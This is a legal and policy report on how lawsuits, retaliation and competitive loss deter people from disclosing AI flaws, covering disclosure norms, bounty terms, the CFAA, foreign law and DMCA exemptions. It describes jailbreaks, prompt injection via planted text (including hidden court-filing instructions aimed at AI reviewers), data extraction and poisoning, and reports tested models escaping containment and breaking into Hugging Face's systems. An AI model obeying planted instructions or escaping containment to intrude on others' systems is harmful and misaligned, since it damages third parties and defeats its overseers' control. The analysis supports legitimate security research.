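# Legal risk, retaliation and competitive loss as deterrents to disclosing AI vulnerabilities

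## What disclosing an AI vulnerability involves

Disclosing an AI vulnerability means telling someone else about a weakness in an AI system, whether the company that runs it, a public body or the general public. The practice comes from software security, where outsiders regularly find bugs that a company's own testers have missed. A company may sue the finder or close their account, an employee who speaks up may lose their job, and a company that publishes its own flaws may help its rivals. When these risks keep people quiet, the flaw remains, and the next person to find it may use it to cause harm.

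A researcher testing a commercial chatbot through an ordinary paid subscription might notice that it sometimes shows her fragments of other customers' conversations. She could keep this to herself, publish it, or tell the vendor, meaning the company that develops or operates the system. She could instead report it to a government agency, such as the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), or to a coordinator, a body that passes reports between finders and vendors, such as the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. She could also sell it, perhaps to a broker whose clients want to use it, in which case the vendor may never hear of it. Keeping quiet is probably the safest option for her, but it does not help the customers whose conversations are leaking.

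### Flaws, vulnerabilities and jailbreaks

"Flaw" is the broadest term for a problem that someone might disclose. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) defines it as a set of conditions or behaviours that lets someone or something violate a policy, written or unwritten, on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system, so a flaw can exist without an attacker and before anyone has been harmed. A vulnerability is a flaw that someone could exploit to cause harm or gain access. Usage varies, however. The CERT/CC definition of a vulnerability, which *On managing vulnerabilities in AI/ML systems* (2021) adopts for machine learning, has nearly the same wording as the definition of a flaw above but covers only violations of a security policy. Many AI problems are flaws under the first definition but violate no security policy.

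AI systems can have several kinds of flaw. A chatbot that lists another customer's chat titles leaks data. A recipe assistant that recommends serving chicken pink in the middle gives unsafe output. An agent is an AI system that acts for its user, for instance by browsing or sending mail. A stranger can hijack one by planting text that it will read, for example to make a shopping agent fill the user's basket with unwanted items. A hiring tool that scores the same CV lower when only the applicant's name changes gives a biased result. Most security teams would call the leak and the hijacking vulnerabilities. The unsafe advice and the biased score need no attacker, and many reporting channels don't cover them.

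A jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce what its safeguards should block. It can be as trivial as making a chatbot swear when its vendor has forbidden it. Vendors worry most about universal jailbreaks, which work across a wide range of questions and so give access to everything the safeguards cover.

Good-faith research is testing done to find and correct flaws, in a way that avoids harm, with the results used mainly to improve safety or security. Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy* (2025) requires testers to exploit a vulnerability no further than it takes to prove that it exists, to keep no data, and not to demand payment or make threats. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, generally presumes good faith in anyone who follows these rules, but it reserves the right to decide. Our researcher would want to stop at the first stray fragment of conversation, because collecting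 a few hundred more would weaken the claim to good faith even though it would strengthen the report.

### From silence to full publication

Disclosures vary in how much they reveal and to whom. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* describes the options. Under no disclosure, everyone who knows about the vulnerability keeps quiet, sometimes because of a non-disclosure agreement, in the hope that attackers will not find it. It is hard to know whether this works, because such cases are not public. In a private disclosure, the vendor warns only its own customers. A limited disclosure gives the public enough information to protect itself but withholds details that would help someone build an attack.

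Full disclosure means publishing all the details of a vulnerability at once, often with a working demonstration and sometimes without warning the vendor. Its supporters argue that customers can then press for a repair and other researchers can check the finding. *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (Hall, Mundahl and Park, 2025) records the objection that attackers can use the flaw before anyone has a defence.

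Most of the software industry has settled on a compromise called coordinated disclosure. The finder reports the vulnerability privately to the vendor, waits for a fix or for an agreed period, often 90 days, and then publishes. The wait protects users, and the prospect of publication gives the vendor a reason to hurry. If the vendor is unresponsive or several vendors are involved, a coordinator can step in. Under its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program*, for example, CISA checks whether a reported vulnerability is real and new, then works through the technical issue with the vendor.

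This arrangement took decades to build. According to Hall and colleagues, people in the late 1980s and 1990s shared bugs through email lists such as Bugtraq, and those who reported them often faced legal threats and attacks on their reputation. CERT/CC has coordinated reports since 1988 and described the method in detail in *The CERT Guide to Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure* (2017). In *Coordinated Disclosure for AI* (2024), Cattell, Ghosh and Kaffee proposed extending the method from security vulnerabilities to algorithmic flaws in general. Two years later, Longpre and colleagues still judged the reporting of AI flaws to be "decades behind" the reporting of software vulnerabilities.

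### What a vendor promises

A vulnerability disclosure policy is a vendor's published set of rules for testing its systems and reporting the flaws found. In July 2026 CISA, the US National Security Agency and agencies from Japan, the Netherlands and the UK issued guidance on writing one, *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026). They recommend that a policy name the systems open to testing, the prohibited methods, the way to report and a time frame for repair and publication. They suggest that vendors acknowledge a report within two or three business days. They also want vendors to offer a legal safe harbor, a promise that research within the rules will not lead to legal action. Their sample wording commits the vendor to treat such research as authorized, and to say so if a third party sues. This may be the most valuable part of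 the document for researchers, because most computer-crime cases depend on authorization, meaning permission to access a computer.

A bug bounty pays for reports of flaws within a stated scope, but it can impose stricter conditions in return. In Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, accepted participants can earn up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. They must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they may not reveal a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has dealt with it. The 2026 guidance from CISA and its partners advises software vendors against blanket restrictions of this kind. Anthropic has a stronger justification than most, since it gives participants a set of harmful biological questions and asks them to extract the answers. Still, a researcher who accepts these terms gives up the right to publish, which is the only means of putting pressure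 on a company that coordinated disclosure leaves to the finder.

Many vendors make no commitments to people who report vulnerabilities. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, looked for the disclosure policies of 264 companies that sell AI products. They found that 36% had no reporting channel, about 8% (21 companies) gave only a contact address, 16% had a policy but offered no payment, and 40% ran a bounty. Only 18% specifically mentioned AI flaws, and the earliest mention, by Tripadvisor in December 2018, excluded them.

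Whether a flaw is reportable depends heavily on its type. In the policies that addressed AI, Piao and colleagues found unauthorized access to data in scope all nine times it came up. Prompt injection, the usual way of hijacking an agent, was in scope ten times out of fourteen, and jailbreaking three times out of eleven. Vendors have substantive reasons for excluding jailbreaks. Google notes in its policy that a jailbreak affects only the user's own session, and other vendors complain of flaws they cannot reproduce or whose security impact nobody has shown.

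In March 2026, after that survey, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that do not qualify as security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It covers hijacked agents if the attack works at least half the time. It excludes jailbreaks, though OpenAI occasionally runs private campaigns for those that involve particular harms. A researcher who found the leaking chatbot would therefore have a fairly clear way to report it at most large vendors, but one who found a jailbreak would have to check the vendor's terms.

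### How AI flaws differ from software bugs

Most consumer AI models run on the vendor's machines, whereas a tester can install a word processor on a spare computer and take it apart without the maker knowing. CERT/CC's *Common Challenges in Vulnerability Analysis and Response* describes many of these models as black boxes behind an API, the interface through which outside programs send requests. The tester usually needs an account, which the vendor sets the terms for and can close. Researchers therefore ask for a technical safe harbor, a promise that they won't lose access for good-faith research, as well as a legal one. The vendor can also change the model overnight, and the researcher may then be unable to show anybody what she saw. These problems are normal for commercial chatbots. Other online services share them, but models that anyone can download do not.

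Testing an AI safeguard also differs from testing ordinary software. A software tester can often prove a break-in with a harmless marker, such as a blank file in a place that should be closed. To find out whether a safeguard blocks dangerous answers, a tester has to ask for them, and a successful test produces one. To the vendor, a careful researcher's account activity may look much like that of someone who wants the answer. Anthropic's bounty addresses this by giving participants separate access for authorized testing. Outside such programmes, the position is less certain. Anthropic's 2025 disclosure policy invited reports of jailbreaks at a separate address but excluded adversarial testing of its models from its scope, which left it unclear whether the safe harbor protected the testing behind a report. If a model has generated child sexual abuse imagery, merely possessing the evidence may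 be a crime, as Longpre and colleagues point out.

Many AI flaws also affect several vendors, because their models are similar or one company has built its product on another's model. *Whisper Leak* (2025), a well-documented case, describes a side-channel attack, which infers private information from indirect traces of a system's operation. The researchers notified 28 providers in June 2025 and delayed publication until November. OpenAI and xAI had acted by August, Mistral by September and Microsoft by October. Other providers declined to fix the flaw, and several never replied despite repeated contact attempts.

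The person who finds a flaw has to notify everyone affected. Longpre and colleagues compared 12 reporting systems and found little evidence that AI developers pass reports on to competitors, even when the competitors' models could plausibly share the flaw. The reporting forms had between 7 and 53 fields, and only three of the systems accepted anonymous reports. It is sometimes unclear whom to notify. Hall and colleagues ask whether someone who finds that a model has memorized private text from its training data should tell the developer, the owner of the data, the people the data describe, or all of them.

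Developers can often fix a software vulnerability with a small change to the code, but Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) write in *From Firewalls to Frontiers* that many of the best-known weaknesses of AI models have no known fix. They cite adversarial examples, images altered so that a classifier mislabels them, on which a decade of research has made little progress. OpenAI likewise states in its policy, as quoted by Piao and colleagues, that model safety issues are not problems that "can be fixed directly". Some vulnerabilities outside AI also lack a complete fix, though they are a smaller share than in AI. Sinha and colleagues give the example of Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers can mitigate but not remove.

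All this strains the 90-day bargain, which assumes that a fix will exist by the end of the wait. CERT/CC reports that in AI it is not always clear what "fixing" a vulnerability would mean. A vendor can block one version of a jailbreak while close variants still work, so publication may expose users however long the finder waits. Sinha and colleagues suggest longer timelines and more coordination among the parties. But CISA and its partners warn in their guidance that long embargoes do not necessarily reduce risk, since attackers may find the same flaw independently, and that embargoes with many participants are more likely to leak. A flaw that many vendors share and none can fully fix is likely to lead to a long embargo with many participants. There is no agreed rule for when to publish, so a vendor may think a researcher published too soon even if the researcher acted in good conscience.

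### Who discloses, and what each may lose

The chatbot subscriber is an outside researcher because she tests the system without working for its vendor. She may face a civil suit or a criminal complaint, and the vendor may close her account. Academics and independent testers face the same risks, and losing access can end a project that depends on one vendor's models. Some of these penalties would be retaliation, meaning they were imposed because someone reported or published a flaw. Others would be routine or mistaken enforcement of the vendor's rules, which can do as much harm but calls for a different remedy.

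An employee or contractor of the vendor may know about the same leak, perhaps months earlier. This person does not need an account or a bounty, but disclosing the leak could jeopardize their job, their later career and any pay that depends on staying on good terms with the company. They could also be sued for breach of confidentiality.

The vendor can also disclose the flaw, and often knows more about it than anyone else. But by disclosing, it can lose customers to a competitor that has the same flaw and says nothing. It may also give rivals useful technical details, or draw the attention of regulators and of lawyers for the people whose conversations leaked.

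Fear of legal action, retaliation or competitive loss can prevent lawful and useful research or disclosure even when nobody carries out a threat. Lawyers and researchers call this a chilling effect.

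## Computer-crime law: when testing a model counts as unauthorized access

The most serious threat to an outside researcher is a hacking charge. In the United States, it would usually come under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), a narrow 1984 law against computer trespass that Congress has since widened several times. Federal prosecutors enforce it, and companies can also sue under it. No court seems to have ruled on whether it covers someone who uses prompts to get around a chatbot's rules.

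### What a prosecutor or plaintiff has to prove

The Act applies to "protected computers", a term courts read broadly enough to cover almost any device with an internet connection, including mobile phones. The servers behind a commercial AI model therefore qualify.

The person must also have accessed the computer "without authorization" or have "exceeded authorized access". In *Ignore Safety Directions. Violate the CFAA?*, a 2024 analysis of attacks on chatbots, Albert, Penney and Siva Kumar report that courts generally equate "without authorization" with "without permission", which clearly covers logging in with a stolen password. Permission can also be withdrawn. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, a 2016 decision of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. The court held that a company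 broke the law by continuing to access Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter from it, even though Facebook's users had willingly shared their passwords. A researcher who opens a new account after a vendor has banned her could face the same argument.

Most people who test AI models have a valid account, so the dispute is usually about whether they exceeded authorized access. A person does this by using permitted access to obtain or alter information in the computer that they are not entitled to obtain or alter. Viewing information probably counts as obtaining it. The access must be intentional, but courts ask only whether it was the person's conscious objective. Albert and colleagues point out that wanting to make the system safer is no defence.

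Other parts of the Act deal with damage, which covers anything that corrupts data or a system or makes it less usable. Courts have found damage where a union's mass emails clogged a company's network, but generally not where someone only saw or copied confidential data. The maximum prison terms below come from section 1030 of the U.S. Code, *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, and apply to first offences in which nobody is hurt.

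| Provision | Conduct | Maximum term |
|---|---|---|
| (a)(2)(C) | Intentional access without or beyond authorization, obtaining information | 1 year, or 5 if done for gain, to further another crime or tort, or if the information is worth over $5,000 |
| (a)(5)(A) | Knowingly sending a program, information, code or command, and so intentionally causing damage | 10 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 |
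| (a)(5)(B) | Intentional access without authorization, recklessly causing damage | 5 years if a listed harm follows, otherwise 1 |
| (a)(5)(C) | Intentional access without authorization, causing damage and loss | 1 year |

The most common listed harm is a loss of at least $5,000 within a year, and a company usually has to show the same loss to sue. This threshold is easy to meet because loss includes the reasonable cost of responding to an offence and assessing the damage, and a few days of a security firm's time could exceed $5,000. A vendor might even try to include the cost of repairing the flaw that the researcher reported. Riana Pfefferkorn's *Shooting the Messenger* (2022) is about this problem. The Supreme Court indicated in 2021 that loss must result from technological harm, such as corrupted files, so such claims should be harder to make.

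### What *Van Buren* decided

In an FBI sting, Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a police database. He had a valid login, but prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access because his department allowed searches only for police work. By that reasoning, anyone who used a website for a purpose its owner had forbidden might be a criminal. In *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research*, Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues (2020) counted four federal appeals courts that accepted this kind of argument and three that rejected it.

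In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court also rejected the theory that an improper motive makes access unauthorized under the CFAA. Under the majority's "gates-up-or-down" test, a person either can or cannot enter a computer, and either can or cannot enter particular areas of it, such as files, folders or databases. Van Buren could enter the database, so his motive was irrelevant. By the same reasoning, a customer who tests a chatbot does not violate the Act merely because the vendor's terms forbid testing, though she may well have breached her contract.

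In a footnote, the majority declined to decide whether only technical barriers can put part of a computer off limits, or whether a contract or policy can too. Suppose a vendor's terms forbid customers to open a folder of other people's files, but the vendor has forgotten to lock it. These terms restrict which files customers may open, whereas the police department's rule restricted what Van Buren could search for. *Van Buren* does not settle whether opening the folder would be a crime.

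The majority's examples also came from ordinary computers. A language model has no obvious folders, and lawyers disagree about what its "areas" are.

### Prompting a model to break its own rules

Siva Kumar and colleagues, writing before *Van Buren*, assessed eight kinds of attack on machine-learning systems and concluded that tricking a model with a crafted input was unlikely to violate the Act. In one of their examples, researchers got the Cylance antivirus engine to accept ransomware as harmless. The researchers had sent the system a query and received a wrong answer, without bypassing any access barrier.

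The Supreme Court then adopted the narrow reading that these scholars had hoped for, yet three of the four became less confident. In their 2024 analysis, Albert and colleagues found support for two readings in the *Van Buren* opinion. Some passages suggest that a person has to enter a forbidden area. On that reading, a customer who types into the box provided has entered nothing, and Albert and colleagues compare her to a thief who stands outside a closed door and tricks the person inside into revealing a secret. Other passages refer to obtaining information "located in particular areas" that are off limits, and a court might apply those words to anything a safety filter was meant to hold back. They conclude that the case for liability is reasonable but not definitive.

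Kilovaty (2024), in *When Manipulating AI Is a Crime*, argued more confidently that prompt injection violates the Act. Kilovaty uses the term for any input crafted to get round a model's restrictions, including jailbreaks. Some of the argument's premises are weaker than others.

It starts from the premise that authorization depends on code, so the gate is down if code stops a user from doing something. This is a fair reading of *Van Buren*, despite the footnote on contracts, but the gate in that case controlled entry to a computer or to part of one. Code can also restrict what a program does for someone already inside. For example, a word processor that blocks printing of a locked document does not divide the computer into areas.

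Kilovaty then treats a model's content restrictions as such a gate, calling them "hard-coded". That is only partly accurate. A vendor may run a separate filter on inputs and outputs, but Albert and colleagues note that the system prompt, the vendor's standing instructions to the model, is ordinary English, and much of a model's tendency to refuse comes from its training. Kilovaty cites the legal scholar Orin Kerr's distinction between a "real barrier" and a "speed bump", and concedes that it is hard to apply to generative AI. A safeguard that users can get past by rewording a question looks more like a speed bump.

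The argument also relies on an analogy with SQL injection, in which an attacker types database commands into a field meant for something else, such as a name. Kerr regards SQL injection as unauthorized and illegal. The techniques are similar, but SQL injection typically lets the attacker read or change someone else's stored records, while a jailbreak typically produces new text. The analogy therefore fits attacks that reach private data much better than those that make a chatbot write something forbidden.

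Kilovaty replies that it makes little difference whether the information was stored or the model generated it on the spot, because the user obtains it either way. This is a plausible reading of "obtains", but it does not show that the user exceeded her authorization. A paragraph that did not exist until she asked for it was not located in any area of the computer, including those off limits to her.

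The last premise, that a carefully engineered prompt is intentional, is sound. This is a problem for researchers because their detailed records can help prove intent.

*Hacking Generative AI* (2025), the full version of Kilovaty's argument, proposes limiting prosecution to harmful and dangerous cases. That would spare most researchers, but the offence itself does not distinguish a dangerous answer from a rude one, so researchers would depend on prosecutors' restraint, which private plaintiffs would not have to exercise.

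The case for liability is therefore weakest when a customer in good standing only jailbreaks the model, and it probably fails there, though Albert and colleagues are right that nobody can guarantee that. They also suggest that treating a model as one big database, with no separate areas, would widen liability. It seems that this would instead narrow it, because a user allowed into the only area has no other area to enter without permission.

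A damage claim is also unlikely unless the jailbreak affects other people. The 2020 analysis held that "reprogramming" a model to do an unintended task would impair its integrity, but a model that has answered one odd request is usually unchanged for the next user. In 2024 Albert and colleagues placed more weight on lasting effects and harm to others. They also raised the defence that punishing someone who had typed only English sentences would violate the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *MBTA v. Anderson* (2008), Boston's transit authority tried to use the Act to stop students giving a conference talk about riding the subway for free, arguing that the talk would transmit "information" that damaged its computers. The judge doubted that the Act covered this, but the case settled without a written opinion on the point.

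### Planting instructions that a model later reads

Someone who hides instructions for an AI agent in a web page or email may never interact directly with the agent's computer. The agent's user is authorized to use that computer and does not know about the hidden instructions. Albert and colleagues therefore think liability for unauthorized access is much less likely than when the attacker types the prompt directly. Khanna, in *Ignore Prior Instructions*, reaches a similar conclusion and calls it a gap in the law, because the attacker bypasses no access restriction and the agent uses only the access it has been given.

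The provision on transmitting harmful commands fits better, because the sender does not need to access anything. But a court would have to accept that an English sentence on a web page is a "program, information, code, or command", and that the person who wrote it caused its transmission even though an unsuspecting user's agent fetched it. Courts have accepted comparable reasoning about cookies, small files that a website places on a visitor's computer. The prosecutor would also have to prove damage and intent to cause it. An instruction that makes a stranger's agent delete files could meet both requirements, but one that makes the agent recommend a different product probably could not.

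Poisoning is a variant in which the attacker plants material in data that will later be used to train a model. Siva Kumar and colleagues thought it was probably a damage offence because it changes the model for everyone. The 2024 analysis is more cautious because the developer, not the attacker, feeds the data to the model.

Judges don't need a hacking law to punish someone for planting instructions for an AI. Bush and Gray (2026), in *AI Prompt-Injection Hacking Creates Emerging Legal Risks*, report that in August 2026 a Connecticut judge sanctioned a litigant who had hidden text in his court filings telling any AI that reviewed them to agree with him. The judge relied on the duty to file in good faith. A researcher's safest test is to plant the text on her own page and send her own agent to read it. This involves no third party's data or system, so the remaining dispute is with the vendor.

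### Extracting training data or model parameters

Models sometimes memorize text from their training data, and a tester can get them to repeat it. Testers can also learn about a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, by sending many queries and studying the answers. In work that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers copied commercial image-recognition models with more than 80% accuracy for under $3 each.

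Under the narrow reading of the Act, the 2020 analysis found no violation in either activity, because the tester asks permitted questions and draws inferences from the replies. It also found no damage, since disclosure leaves the system intact. Under the broad reading, which *Van Buren* has since displaced, breaching a ban on reverse engineering in the terms of service might have created liability.

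This conclusion is more secure for parameters than for training data. A copy built from answers is the tester's own reconstruction, and nobody has opened the file in which the vendor keeps the original. Memorized text existed before the tester asked for it, and the vendor may have kept the underlying data private. If a court stressed where information is located, it could decide that the tester had obtained something off limits. If it required the tester to enter a forbidden area, she would be in the clear. Most such research probably falls outside the Act, but extracting private records is riskier than jailbreaking. (Copyright, contract and trade-secret law raise separate problems.)

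Breaking into the server that holds the parameters carries a clearer legal risk. Siva Kumar and colleagues found that exploiting bugs in the software around a model would violate the Act under any interpretation.

### Reaching another user's data through an agent

An agent may have access to mailboxes, calendars and files that belong to many people. If a tester manipulates it into giving her somebody else's email, she has very probably exceeded her authorization. Vendors separate user accounts with code, and another customer's mailbox is as clearly off limits as a restricted folder on a police computer. It should make no difference that she asked the agent in English instead of bypassing the access controls herself. The SQL injection analogy works here because the tester gets stored records that the system was supposed to keep from her.

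If a chatbot shows a subscriber a stranger's conversation unprompted, her main defence would be that she did not intend to obtain it. If she then repeats the steps to collect more, she is obtaining the conversations intentionally. A tester can avoid much of this problem by creating two accounts and trying to access one from the other. Borrowing a colleague's account with permission is legally riskier, because users' consent did not help Power Ventures once Facebook had objected.

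Cross-user leaks are among the flaws vendors most want to hear about, but testing for them carries more legal risk than testing for jailbreaks, which many vendors exclude from their policies.

### When the agent does the hacking

Several disputes in 2026 concerned AI agents that entered other people's systems. They bear on who counts as "accessing" a computer and what that person must intend, though none was about a researcher reporting a flaw.

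Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on Amazon for a logged-in customer. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep its AI products out, and sued in November 2025. In March 2026 a district court sided with Amazon. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), the court reasoned that the customers' permission did not replace Amazon's. The Ninth Circuit lifted the resulting order on August 4. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains that the outcome depended on how Comet works. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions back, but only the customer's own browser communicates with Amazon, so the judges concluded that the customer accesses Amazon, using the assistant as a tool. In September the court rejected a further attempt by Amazon and left the ruling in place, as MediaPost's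 *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reported.

A researcher who sends an agent to probe a website should probably assume that the law will treat her as the one who accessed it. But the decision also helps researchers. The judges worried that Amazon's theory could make ordinary users criminals, and they applied the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. A defence lawyer could make the same argument about jailbreaks. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the opinion is narrow, since the judges disclaimed any "new legal regime governing agentic AI" and left Amazon free to restrict its users by contract.

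Intent was harder to judge in the Hugging Face case. In July 2026, OpenAI tested several models' hacking abilities with reduced safeguards. The models escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, taking about 17,000 actions in under two days. Anthropic then disclosed that its own models had entered three organizations' systems during tests. Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish argue in *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) that running such a model with safeguards off and a route to the internet could count as reckless, and that the CFAA already punishes reckless damage.

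Cohen and colleagues' argument has a gap, because under the provision they cite, recklessness applies to the damage, and the access itself must still be intentional. Their main precedent is *United States v. Morris* (1991), which upheld the conviction of a student whose self-copying program spread across university and military computers. But Morris wrote the program to enter those machines, even though he did not intend the harm. A company that believed it had sealed the test environment can say it intended no access at all. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that no court has decided how to measure intent when an AI system causes the intrusion.

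A lawsuit under California law may provide an answer sooner. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI over the breach. Lotz (2026), in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*, reports the nonprofit's claim that OpenAI's staff caused the access "either with actual knowledge or in willful blindness". The state's computer-crime statute covers anyone who knowingly "causes" access without permission, which fits the facts better than the federal wording. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) adds that the complaint invokes a California law, in force since January, that bars defendants from arguing that their AI acted autonomously. The plaintiff presumably still has to prove that OpenAI acted knowingly. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit". In November, California itself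 sued the company over the same breach.

These theories could also reach a small research team whose testing agent goes out of scope. Cohen and colleagues advise companies to record each decision to reduce safeguards, who approved it and what containment they relied on. Independent testers would be wise to do the same.

### The Justice Department's policy on good-faith research

In May 2022 the Department of Justice announced that federal prosecutors should not charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. The policy's definition is narrower than the general one because the researcher must access the computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw or vulnerability. As in the general definition, the researcher must also try to avoid harm and use the findings mainly to improve security or safety. Someone who looks for a flaw in order to extort the owner does not qualify.

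The Department of Justice also resolved, for federal prosecutors, much of what the Supreme Court left open about contracts in *Van Buren*. Under *9-48.000*, the part of the department's manual that contains the policy, prosecutors should charge a person with exceeding authorized access only where code or configuration divides the computer into areas. Ordinary breaches of terms of service or workplace rules are not enough.

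How far the policy covers AI research depends on the flaw. Testing whether a stranger can hijack an agent is clearly security research. A jailbreak tester can argue that a broken safeguard is a vulnerability, but a prosecutor might reply that it is a content problem. Someone who checks whether a hiring tool marks down applicants with certain names is not looking for a security flaw. The word "safety" in the definition does not extend the policy to such tests, because it describes how the researcher must use the results, and the purpose of the access must still be to find a security flaw. Federal News Network's *DoJ revising vulnerability disclosure framework to encourage AI red teaming* reported in 2024 that the department wanted to encourage independent "security and safety research" through its separate guidance on disclosure programmes, but such guidance does not change the charging policy.

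Bias testers are better off relying on the limits of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) itself. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics planned to test job sites for discrimination in ways that would break the sites' terms of service. A federal court found that this would not be a crime under the CFAA.

The policy remained in the department's manual in May 2026. The 2022 press release is now labeled "archived", but the label applies only to the announcement. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which directs the Attorney General to prioritize CFAA cases against people who use AI to access computers illegally. The order targets access that is already illegal, so it does not obviously conflict with the policy. It could still unsettle researchers who use AI agents to look for flaws, because their work may at first resemble the conduct prosecutors have been told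 to prioritize.

The policy protects researchers only from federal prosecutors. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* notes that it does not affect civil suits or state computer-crime laws. In *DOJ's New CFAA Policy is a Good Start* (2022), the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, objected that the policy does not bind courts and that a future administration can withdraw it at any time. A vendor can reduce the remaining risk by promising not to sue, but that promise covers only the vendor's own systems.

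### The United Kingdom, Germany and Portugal

As written, British law is broader than the CFAA. Under section 1 of the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person commits an offence by causing a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access they know is unauthorized. The prosecution need not prove that the person got past a barrier or obtained any information. Access is unauthorized if whoever controls that access has not consented to access "of the kind in question", so a vendor might argue that it consented to ordinary chats but not to attacks. A jailbreaker could reply that she used the model in the only way it can be used, by sending it text. The maximum sentence is two years, or ten for the separate offence of recklessly impairing a computer.

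The 1990 Act had no defence for security research at the end of 2025. That December, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for people who find and share vulnerabilities within set safeguards. His statement may influence prosecutors, but a researcher cannot rely on it in court.

Germany's central offence, section 202a of the Criminal Code, is narrower in that the offender must overcome special protection to reach data not intended for them. It carries up to three years in prison. The offence seems to cover reaching another user's mailbox, but jailbreaks again seem a poor fit. German courts do not require the protection to be strong, however. In 2024 a court in Aachen upheld a €3,000 fine against a programmer who found a plain-text password in a company's software and used it to look at the company's database. He then helped make the flaw public.

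The German justice ministry published a draft law in November 2024 that would have exempted researchers who intended to find and report a vulnerability and went no further than necessary. The governing coalition collapsed that month and the draft lapsed. The coalition that took office in 2025 promised legal certainty for security research, but had not enacted an exemption by the end of that year.

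Portugal has gone furthest of the three. Decree-Law 125/2025, published in December 2025 and in force since April 2026, added an article to the Cybercrime Law that exempts certain security research from punishment. Researchers must act solely to find vulnerabilities that they did not create and to improve security by disclosing them. They must report what they find immediately to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, and delete any data within ten days of the repair. They may not seek payment beyond their normal professional earnings, which could exclude people who live on bug bounties. The law also rules out methods including phishing, denial-of-service attacks and deliberate changes to data.

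The terms of Portugal's exemption suit someone who finds that an AI agent leaks users' emails. They are less helpful to a jailbreak researcher, who would have to persuade a court that a chatbot's bad answer is a vulnerability, and they offer no obvious protection to someone testing for bias. The exemption also covers only Portuguese law, so a researcher in Lisbon who tests a model on servers in California could meet every condition and still face a claim under American law.

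## Copyright, contract, trade-secret and content law

A researcher whose testing is legal under computer-crime law may still bypass an access control protected by copyright law, breach a contract, reveal a trade secret or generate an image that is a crime to possess. For ordinary jailbreak testing, the copyright claim is probably the weakest and the contract claim the easiest to make. The law on child sexual abuse imagery is the most dangerous, because good intentions offer very little defense.

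### What section 1201 prohibits

Section 1201 of the 1998 Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) forbids circumventing a technological measure, such as encryption, that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. Congress mainly wanted to stop people from breaking the protection on films, music and similar works to pirate them. But software is also a copyrighted work, so the section can apply to someone who breaks a digital lock to look for flaws in a program, even if she never distributes a copy.

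To circumvent a measure means to descramble or decrypt a work, or otherwise to "avoid, bypass, remove, deactivate, or impair" the measure, without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if people ordinarily have to apply some information, process or treatment, with the owner's authority, to gain access to the work. A password is the standard example.

Anyone injured by a violation can sue for their losses or for statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 per act. If a court counted every prompt as a separate act, statutory damages for a thousand prompts would be at least $200,000. Criminal penalties apply only to wilful violations for commercial advantage or private gain.

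Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can exempt particular classes of works from the prohibition, on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. The Register must consult the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. According to the final rule in the Federal Register (2024), supporters of an exemption must show that the prohibition will more likely than not hinder lawful uses over the following three years. The Register also considers the effects on education, research and the market for the works. The number of exemptions grew from two in 2000 to more than two dozen in 2024.

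The DMCA exemption for good-faith security research is a poor fit for commercial chatbots. The researcher must have lawfully acquired the device she tests or have the system owner's authorization. It is also unclear whether a biased answer counts as a security flaw.

### The 2024 petition for AI research

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption that would let researchers circumvent access controls on generative AI models to study bias. Several supporters asked for a broader exemption covering "trustworthiness" research, meaning good-faith testing for bias, discrimination, infringement or harmful outputs. They included the bug-bounty company HackerOne, academics from MIT, Princeton and Stanford, and the Hacking Policy Council, which campaigns for legal protection of security research. The Justice Department's computer-crime section and Senator Mark Warner wrote to the Copyright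 Office to stress the value of such work.

The opponents included film, music, game and news companies, an association of app developers, and the bodies that license copy protection for DVDs and Blu-ray discs. They argued that the exemption was far too broad. For instance, they said that manufacturers were building AI into disc players, so a rule about AI systems might allow people to break the protection on films. They also argued that the supporters had not identified any lock they needed to break, and that the vendors' terms of service were the obstacle for researchers.

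NTIA sided with the researchers in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), proposing an exemption modelled on the one for security research but without the requirement for a lawfully acquired device or the owner's permission. Most of the research in question had no such permission. NTIA accepted the academics' account of a chilling effect, which they supported with an open letter signed by more than 350 researchers. It also asked the Copyright Office to say so explicitly if it thought a technique fell outside section 1201.

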